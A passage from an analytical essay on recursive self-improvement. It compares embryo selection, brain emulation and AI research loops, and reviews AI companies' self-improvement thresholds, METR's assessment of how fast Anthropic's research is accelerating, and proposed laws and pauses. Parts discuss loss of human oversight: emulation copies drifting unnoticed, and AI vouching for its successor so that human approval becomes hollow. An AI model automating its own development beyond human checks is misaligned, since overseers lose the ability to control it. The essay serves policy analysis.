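The copies could also work on the emulation software. They might find, for example, that it simulates chemical details that don't affect thought. If leaving these out doubles its speed, every copy can switch to the new version within hours and work on the next improvement twice as fast.

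Copying an emulation or speeding it up may not produce better ideas, however. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's life. Emulated scientists would start with far more ability than a dog, but speed would not help them understand anything beyond human minds. For that, they would have to redesign the emulated brain, which requires understanding how it works, though copying it may not.

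Even without that step, the effects could be enormous. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky describes a 1998 model by Hanson in which companies can freely turn computers into skilled workers by running emulations. The world economy then doubles in a matter of months, although nobody in the model is smarter than people today. The growth comes mostly from self-replication, because companies can copy workers as easily as they can build computers.

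### The four questions in one table

In this table, the automated share for human enhancement means the share of the work done by enhanced people. The entries for enhancement and emulation are rough judgments, while those for AI come from the estimates discussed in earlier sections.

| Technology | Does the loop reach the thing that does the improving? | Automated share | Generation time | Do gains per cycle grow or shrink? |
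|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Yes, if the children become researchers | Close to zero for decades | 25 to 30 years | Probably shrink as useful variants become common |
| Iterated embryo selection | Yes, but only after the laboratory rounds end | Close to zero until the children grow up | About 5 years in the laboratory, then 25 or more | Large at first, then shrink as variants run out |
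| Brain–computer interfaces | Only slightly | Small, unless an AI does the thinking | Years for each new device | Unknown, probably small |
| Whole brain emulation | Yes | Could approach 100% | Hours or days, once the first emulation works | Unknown |
| AI research | Partly | About 26% at Anthropic in August 2026 | Almost none for some software, months for a new model | Unknown, since estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1 |

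Even after enhanced children grow up, the share of research they do limits how much they can speed up their field. Suppose that people selected as embryos eventually do 5% of the work in genetics, and do it 20% faster than their colleagues. By Amdahl's law, the whole field would speed up by less than 1%.

A high share isn't sufficient either, as Sienicki and Sienicki caution about AI. If emulated engineers did all the programming but had to wait for people to scan more brains, the speed of scanning could limit progress.

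### Why a childhood matters so much

Human enhancement could have large gains per cycle and still be a weak loop because each cycle is slow. Suppose, very generously, that each enhanced generation is twice as good at research as the last, and that a generation takes 30 years. Suppose also that each new version of AI is only 10% better at research, but a new version comes out every four months. AI would double its research ability in less than three years. If the gains stayed at 10%, it would be about 5,300 times as good after 30 years and 90 versions.

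Human enhancement is the weaker loop in this example only because of the generation time. If enhanced children could become researchers in four months, it would be by far the stronger one. Better genetics can shorten the laboratory stage of iterated selection from five years to one, but the children still have to grow up and be educated.

Yudkowsky's account of the first nuclear reactor shows the same effect in a physical process. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's reactor produced about 1.0006 new neutrons for each one in the previous generation. Most neutrons appeared almost immediately, but about 0.6% came later, from the decay of other atoms. The reaction needed these late neutrons to keep growing, so it doubled only every two minutes, and Fermi's team shut it down after 28 minutes. With the same multiplication from the immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second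 and grown as much in 1.4 seconds as it did in those 28 minutes.

### Less attention, or later attention

The argument from speed hardly applies to embryo selection, because the loop is slow enough to give people time to respond. Legislators could watch a generation of selected children grow up before many of them had children. If the scores used to select embryos had harmful side effects, clinics could stop using them. The harm to children already born might be permanent, but it would grow more slowly than harm from a software loop.

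Emulation needs a different approach because its self-improvement loop is not running today but could be very fast if it ever starts. A regulator who looked only at the loop's current strength would ignore emulation until it was almost too late. Researchers would probably emulate insects and then small mammals before people, which would give some warning, and governments could attach precautions to those steps. But the warning might be short if scanning was already good and the last obstacle was an error in the neuron model, because correcting that error could suddenly turn a series of failures into a working emulation.

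A slow self-improvement loop is a reason for less urgent attention, while one that is still far in the future is a reason to monitor progress now and add precautions later. The proportionality claim can distinguish these cases only if it specifies whether to assess a technology's loop as it is today or as it might become.

Under this claim, a technology can also deserve attention because it contributes to another self-improvement loop. In *New Paper* (2013), MIRI considered whether iterated embryo selection would help people build safe AI before they built AI of some arbitrary kind. More intelligent people might be wiser about the risks, but they might also speed up AI development more than safety research, because AI development is easier to divide among many people. MIRI didn't know which effect would be larger.

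In 2026 this is a weak reason to worry about embryo selection. A child born in 2027 will turn 25 in 2052, and AI will probably have changed a great deal by then. If one technology has an important effect on the other, it is more likely that AI will speed up the biology.

Some reasons for precaution have nothing to do with a self-improvement loop. Ishii worries that embryo selection will give parents false expectations, lead people to treat children as objects, and increase stigma against certain traits. He wants policymakers to consider prohibiting it, though they might eventually allow cautious use for serious diseases that appear late in life. Someone defending the proportionality claim could fairly reply that most of these are ethical problems rather than safety problems, but a ban would still be a much stronger precaution than the loop alone could justify.

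### Starting from human values

The argument about inherited faults may be weaker for people than for AI. An enhanced child would still have a human brain and grow up among other people, who could get to know the child over many years. An emulation would begin with the memories and values of a person who already had a track record. Engineers would not have to create goals from nothing in either case. The EA Forum post *Biological superintelligence* even proposes the biological route as a solution to AI safety.

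Vinge had also hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building AI. The best outcome he could imagine was that people "would become their own successors", with any injustice softened by the memory of where they came from. But the methods he looked at did not convince him. Enhancing some individuals could create what one of his reviewers called "a rather sinister elite". Humans also evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind designed from scratch might be kinder than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon".

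Both sides have a point, because human values vary widely. Most people don't want to destroy humanity, which no one can confidently assume about an AI with unknown goals. But dictators have human values too, and none has ever had a million loyal copies of themselves working at a hundred times normal speed. We have much less evidence about how people would behave with that much power than about how they behave with ordinary amounts.

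The values of enhanced humans and emulations might also change over time. Vinge thought a mind would have to keep growing to live indefinitely, and wondered what fellow-feeling it could eventually have for the person it used to be. With embryo selection, any change would be slow, and each generation would form its values partly by living with the previous one. Emulations could change much faster. A small modelling error might make a copy less patient or less sympathetic without affecting its work, and a company might deliberately edit its copies to be more obedient. If the company then made more copies of whichever version worked hardest, a change in values could spread through most of the workforce before anyone noticed.

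One possible safeguard is to keep an unedited copy of the original person and ask it to assess each new version, much as ReSI compares each new model with the original. The copy would know its own values far better than a written test could describe them. This check would work well for small edits, but less well once the new versions could outthink the original, or if the company had chosen the wrong person to copy.

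## Measuring self-improvement at AI companies

Of the technologies compared so far, only AI research has a self-improvement loop that has changed noticeably within a year, so it is the first to need a working test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy that lists dangerous capabilities and the precautions for each, and all three policies include the ability to speed up or automate AI research.

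A test could measure how fast AI is improving compared with some earlier period, what share of the development work is automated, or whether the loop is closed, meaning that AI could carry out every step of building its successor without people. These measures can give different results. A company could double its speed by buying more computers without automating any more of the work, or it could automate 90% of the work and still be slowed by the people doing the rest.

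### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's threshold is mainly about speed. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July 2026, which has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
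2. This is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

*Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's risk assessments, describes the concern behind the threshold as AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, in AI and in other fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development. The threshold works as an early warning, so a company can cross it while the risk of a catastrophe is still low.

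OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model is "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model to a stricter security standard. A model is "Critical" if it can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI defines as fully automated AI research. It would meet this threshold by being a research agent that outperforms human scientists, or by leading to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, if that pace lasted several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI reportedly gave a model its first High rating for self-improvement.

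The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level once its use in AI development has made progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost.

| Threshold | What it mainly measures | What it triggers |
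|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Speed, and whether AI is the cause | An early warning |
| OpenAI, High | How much help each researcher gets | Stricter security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A closed loop, or a fivefold speed-up | A halt to development until safeguards are specified |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed | Stricter security and a safety review |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Automated share | Stricter security still, and a safety review |

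A speed threshold can take effect late. If OpenAI's models started to improve five times as fast and the company waited three months to be sure, it would make as much progress before acting as it previously made in fifteen months. Anthropic's wording partly avoids this delay because it also counts progress that the company expects, but a forecast is easier to dispute than a measurement.

Anthropic's second condition excludes a company that doubles its pace of progress by spending more. This exclusion makes more sense for predicting future progress than for judging whether society can keep up, since progress would be just as fast whatever caused it. Growth in spending eventually runs into limits, whereas AI that speeds up research may soon speed it up further.

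### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure the loop from outside is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes it in detail. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that they neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

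The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Cunningham and colleagues also used. METR found that Anthropic's models improved on this index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Unreleased models affected this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including the newest unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The unreleased models also make it less likely that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, and otherwise continued at its old pace, as someone who saw only the public models could argue.

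The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on METR's assumptions about how the difficulty of the tests is distributed. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The index has no natural unit, which is a version of the problem that Chalmers's argument ran into. If a model gains 10 points one year and 19 the next, progress has nearly doubled only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point lower down.

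When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do, which could make the comparison misleading.

METR based its overall conclusion partly on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

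METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. The interviews show why the cause is hard to settle. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

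METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

### What outsiders could not check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that this information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

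A detailed account of why a company's research has sped up could help others speed up theirs, so the best evidence about recursive self-improvement is also among the most sensitive. The best compromise available may be to give an outside group full access but no right to publish. The public then has to trust that group's judgement, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

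METR disclosed several things that bear on that trust. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic withdrew from a planned check on how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

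Anthropic had mixed incentives. The company was about to go public, as Salvaggio points out, and investors might welcome news that its research was accelerating. But crossing the threshold would invite demands for more precautions. METR's independence only partly protects against the influence of these incentives, because Anthropic still decided which evidence to share with METR and which the public could see.

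### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

According to Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026, AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the private report also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From its figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

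In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the papers for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

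After reading METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. On her reading, both conditions seem to hold, because progress is about twice as fast and AI is probably the main reason. She relied on METR's published conclusions, since she had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence.

People can interpret the policy's wording differently and so disagree even about the same data. METR's baseline is the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year on average over METR's period and by 12 points a year in its fastest sustained stretch. If it now rises by 19 points a year, progress is 1.9 times the average but only about 1.6 times the fastest rate. METR lists an unusually slow historical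 period as one reason its estimate could be too high.

Another ambiguity is how much of the doubling AI has to cause. If progress is exactly twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. A strict reader could say this falls short, though the policy requires only that the doubling be plausibly due to AI. The threshold also concerns overall capabilities, while METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks.

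The estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is much too small to matter. Who has the burden of proof matters more. If Anthropic must act unless it can rule out a doubling, it had reason to act by August, but if someone must first show that progress has doubled, the question was still open in November. The first rule seems better for an early warning, since a false alarm does less harm than a warning that arrives after the event. But Anthropic would have to adopt that rule in advance, because a company that decides case by case will be tempted to wait for more data.

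### How much of the speed comes from AI

METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up is also disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is below 50%. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli's argument is about the compute that researchers use to test their ideas. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computers to test them, and those computers account for some of the speed-up.

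Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI made a company's research labour five times as effective, progress would be about 2.4 times as fast with no extra compute. If the company also used five times as much research compute, progress would be five times as fast, and nearly half of the improvement (measured in doublings) would come from the compute.

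Whether this affects Anthropic's threshold depends on what "due to AI" means. The company may have bought the extra computers because AI gave it more experiments worth running. In that case AI caused the purchase, but a shortage of chips would still have prevented the acceleration. Anthropic's second condition treats AI and compute as competing explanations, but the acceleration may have required both.

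Cotra starts from the same assessment and reaches a more dramatic conclusion, that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Her argument has four steps:

1. Capabilities depend on both training compute and better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, she uses 2 to 3.
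2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments doesn't grow any faster, the increase in labour has to be the *square* of the increase in progress, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.
4. After several months at that pace, the necessary gain is perhaps 10 times.

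The first step is easy to check. If training compute originally supplied a third of progress and algorithms supplied the rest, doubling the overall rate of progress without any increase in compute's contribution requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast. If each originally supplied half, algorithms must improve three times as fast.

A tenfold gain here means that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff report a similar gain. In informal polls in October, they estimated that the best internal model sped up their own work about 12-fold on average. But staff voted by adding emoji to messages, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

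Tadepalli's point also weakens the second step of Cotra's argument. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour would have to be 6.25 times as effective with the usual amount of research compute, but only about 3.1 times as effective if Anthropic had twice that amount. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth without knowing how much compute Anthropic uses for experiments.

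Forecasts depend on how large a gain in labour the current doubling required. If the gain was tenfold, AI is already doing an enormous amount, and further doublings will be hard to get without much more automation. Cotra nevertheless thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, and says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation depends on the returns to research, and published estimates of those returns fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration.

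### Lines of code

Anthropic's figures are larger than METR's, mostly because they measure something different. Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80% of its new code, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount merged per day had hardly changed between 2021 and 2024.

Anthropic itself says eight times almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. A program can grow longer without doing more. Engineers may also ask AI for code that they would never have spent their own time on. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but if nobody would have made them without Claude, Anthropic did not save four years of research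 time.

Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what eight times as much code implies for research output (Kwa 2026). If each line is as good and as concise as before, Kwa finds that standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output. This is a personal estimate that others at METR disagree with, and it depends heavily on the assumption about code quality. Anthropic says many of its staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

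The proportion of research and development work that AI leads is a better measure of the automated share. At Anthropic, it had reached 26% by August. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

Even this measure can mislead, because AI's share of the work can rise when AI does new tasks as well as when it takes over existing ones. If a team completes 74 tasks a month and AI agents start doing another 26 that the team had never thought worth doing, AI now does 26% of the work, but the original 74 tasks take as long as before. A regulator who wanted to use the automated share as a threshold would need to find out what proportion of the previous work AI had taken over, weighted by how much time that work used to take.

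### Asking people how much faster they are

Surveys are meant to capture the whole effect of AI on someone's work, including the parts that don't involve code. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with working without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains what a fourfold gain would literally mean. Anthropic would be equally satisfied with keeping its AI or with losing it and having technical staff who worked four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood Research considered a gain of that size very unlikely. Staff may have answered an easier question, such as how much faster they finish the tasks they now give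 to AI.

METR's own survey (2026) suggests that wording matters a good deal. The median reported increase in the *value* of respondents' work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question, but the median increase in *speed* was 3 times. People can finish tasks much faster without producing much more of value, especially if AI doesn't speed up the important tasks.

METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on such a survey. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse response options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from models at the time was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it,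 which is roughly what the July threshold now covers.

A controlled experiment would normally show how much AI helps. In one that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR tried again with newer tools, but the method no longer gave reliable results. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most reluctant to give it up, so the remaining volunteers would make it look less useful than it is. Some programmers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

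So the most reliable method stopped working as AI became more useful, and the measures that remain give very different answers:

| Measure | Result | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer, spring 2026 against 2024 | 8 times | Volume of one kind of output |
| Anthropic staff survey, March 2026 | 4 times | Perceived output per person |
| METR survey, value of work | 1.4 to 2 times | Perceived value per person |
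| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 12 times | Perceived speed of one's own work |
| Work led by AI at Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | Automated share |
| Anthropic's index scores, since October 2025 | 1.9 times | Speed of improvement in the models |

These figures are consistent with one another. If people do their own work four times as fast but still have to wait for experiments to finish, the company's models may improve only slightly faster. The last row comes closest to measuring what Anthropic's threshold is about. But no row shows whether AI could run the loop without people, which depends on the work that people still do.

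### Research that a computer cannot mark

AI does best at research when someone has already defined success. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of speeding up a program that trains a small AI as much as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

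In a more open-ended test, Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to find ways for a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one. It scored them by how much of the gap they closed between the results of weak supervision and training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

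Salvaggio attributes this pattern to how models are trained and tested. Much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the patterns that led to correct answers more likely. The method works where a program can check the answer. Most benchmarks that measure progress also need automatic checking, so Salvaggio doubts that rising scores reflect similar gains in the rest of research.

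Salvaggio's main evidence is a study from the summer of 2026 that tested whether AI agents could do AI research. The researchers took questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so that the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had to design experiments, run them and interpret the results without seeing the papers. The scientists who had worked on each question then graded the agents' attempts.

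By Salvaggio's account, the agents could build the software for the experiments but failed badly at the rest. They made poor use of feedback and stuck with approaches that were obviously not working. The researchers concluded that trial and error cannot lead agents to choose good hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, or recognize "that an approach has failed and the right move is to start over".

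This is strong evidence against a closed loop at that time, because designing a successor requires choosing questions and abandoning bad ideas. It is weaker evidence about speed. The agents worked alone, whereas at Anthropic a person can notice after an hour that an agent is stuck and redirect it. The graders had spent months on these questions, so they may have judged different but reasonable approaches harshly. Companies have also developed stronger models since the summer.

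Anthropic has some evidence that AI's research judgement is improving. It took 129 real sessions in which a researcher had made a wrong turn, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's proposed next step was better than the researcher's. The proposal from the best model of November 2025 was judged better in 51% of cases, and that from the best model of April 2026 in 64%. Because Anthropic picked moments when people went wrong, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The judge may also share the models' blind spots. The increase is more informative than either percentage alone, since every model was tested on the same 129 cases.

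Anthropic also argues that its research could keep accelerating even if AI never developed good judgement, because major new ideas are years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If people only had to set the direction, and this was 5% of the original work, Amdahl's law would allow research to go up to 20 times as fast. A company could therefore pass every speed threshold in the table of company policies while people remained part of the loop. Salvaggio is probably right that present systems can't improve themselves unaided, but a regulator who waited for a closed loop would miss most of the acceleration that the argument from speed is about.

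### Tests that run out

Measurements may get worse as models improve. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure. METR also notes that the benchmarks behind Anthropic's index are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models get almost everything right. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

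Saturation makes a speed threshold harder to apply. If a model scores 96% on a test and its successor scores 98%, the test can't show whether the successor is slightly or vastly better. Harder tests would help, but a task that takes a skilled person a month is slow and expensive to create, and the company may have a new model before the testers have finished.

Evaluators have responded by relying more on what companies tell them. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to assess the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and ran a few tests of its own. Its main evidence was Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee, and background information on earlier models. A company can easily supply such evidence without revealing how its research works, but an evaluator can't use it to detect a measure the company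 has left out.

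## Self-improvement as a trigger for laws, agreements and pauses

An AI company can decide for itself whether it has crossed its own threshold, and it can reword the threshold later. A law, or an agreement between rivals, has to work for people who distrust the company and know little about its research. Most existing texts either omit self-improvement or mention it in terms that would be hard to apply.

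### What the existing texts cover

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines for AI. One of these was that "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval" (quoted in Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*).

This sentence combines self-replication with self-improvement, and it doesn't require the improvement to be recursive. Read literally, it would apply to a program that adjusts its own settings for one narrow task. But a company could automate all its research and still comply, as long as a person approved each new version.

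That approval might not mean much. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) compares it to a judge's bail decision after an AI has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges defer to a fairly simple system in a familiar setting, engineers will find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI that vouches for its successor.

Unlike the Beijing statement, the EU's AI Act is legally binding. Companies can follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. The code lists the abilities to self-improve and to automate AI research among the possible sources of large-scale risk. But the Act's duties apply mainly to models placed on the EU market. A model that a company uses only for its own research could fall outside them, even though the self-improvement loop would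 run within that research.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers internal use more directly. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and regularly send summaries of their risk assessments to the state. The law defines catastrophic risk by the resulting harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident, so self-improvement matters only as a possible cause of such harm. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to bring it closer to California's law, and it also defines risk by severe harm.

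Chan and colleagues cite all three sets of rules when they conclude that mandatory reporting either covers internal AI research poorly or doesn't specify which indicators companies must report. California officials could therefore receive a summary that accurately describes a company's safeguards but doesn't mention that its research has doubled in speed.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, defines artificial superintelligence partly by a system's potential to modify or enhance its own functions. The bill would require developers to put advanced systems through a government testing programme before deploying them. How far this requirement would cover self-improvement depends largely on whether "deploying" a model includes using it to build the next one.

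### Reporting before restricting

Chan and colleagues would start by requiring companies to report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors. To help predict whether an intelligence explosion is possible, companies would report indicators such as how they divide research spending among staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power to run AI researchers. To help detect the start of one, they would report indicators such as the share of research contributions made by AI and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. They would also report how they decide to give AI more research work, who oversees that work, and any incidents.

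The first group is useful because published estimates of returns to research rely on poor substitutes for these figures. A government with several companies' real spending data could narrow the estimates without publishing anything that would help a competitor.

Independent evaluators could also test models before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company. Chan and colleagues point to US nuclear regulators, who station inspectors at power plants, and to the agency that supervises national banks. These inspectors could also carry out comprehension audits. The strictest rules would apply only to companies at the frontier of AI research ability, or above a set level of it.

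Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now supports some of this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines possible US legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and wider measures to pace AI development. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, which would close the main gap in the European rules. Amodei adds that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect companies from being sued (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

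Reporting lets a government see that the loop is speeding up but doesn't slow it down. Chan and colleagues therefore also want governments to consider limiting how much capabilities can increase in a given period, and to prepare ways to check that companies comply. Data centre operators could develop the ability to pause particular AI research jobs. Some automated research might have to run on computers without an internet connection.

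Chan and colleagues warn that these powers carry their own risks, since a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except the one it favours. They also recommend emergency plans for mass job losses or a loss of control, and war games in which officials practise responding to an intelligence explosion. Officials could start on both now, without agreeing on a definition of recursive self-improvement.

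### Where routine development ends

Any restriction must distinguish ordinary AI development from the kind that calls for special precautions. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US nonprofit, started a project on this distinction in August 2026 with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) announced an $875,000 grant.

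The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) expects recursive self-improvement to arrive gradually. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes improvements that compound across models, the tools they use, and the software that coordinates groups of AI agents. IST finds broad agreement that this is a serious security risk, but no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause.

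Krystal Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the project's first article, discusses how to distinguish routine development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because the same model can be part of a weak or a strong self-improvement loop. A model that suggests code to an engineer might need no special precautions. The risks are different if a company lets a thousand copies of that model choose experiments, run them and change the training code, even though the model's test scores are the same.

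A more detailed proposal comes from a Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), whose title means "When AI starts building itself". It criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for basing their policy proposals on capabilities and catastrophic risks without regulating the parts of the loop, and suggests five levels:

| Level | What AI does | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research | No extra limits |
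| 2 | Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal | Isolation and logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes a system's structure | Limited access to resources, compulsory outside tests |
| 4 | Most of the research process | A special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | The complete loop | No unsupervised development, and joint international assessment of every experiment |

The commentary would also keep any one system from controlling every stage, so that an AI that proposes a change doesn't also judge whether it was safe. This directly addresses inherited faults, much as ReSI's fixed gate does.

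The levels match the danger less well. An optimising compiler would be at level 2 and need isolation, although it poses no special risk. Level 4 starts when AI does most of the research, but the loop may still be fairly weak at that point. A regulator would also have to choose how to measure AI's share of the research.

### What 25 researchers thought of red lines

Field and colleagues interviewed AI researchers about these questions in August and September 2025. They invited 182 people and 25 agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits.

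Twenty of the 25 people interviewed considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. These proportions may not hold for AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on the subject and others through personal recommendations, and people who think about a risk are probably more willing to be interviewed about it.

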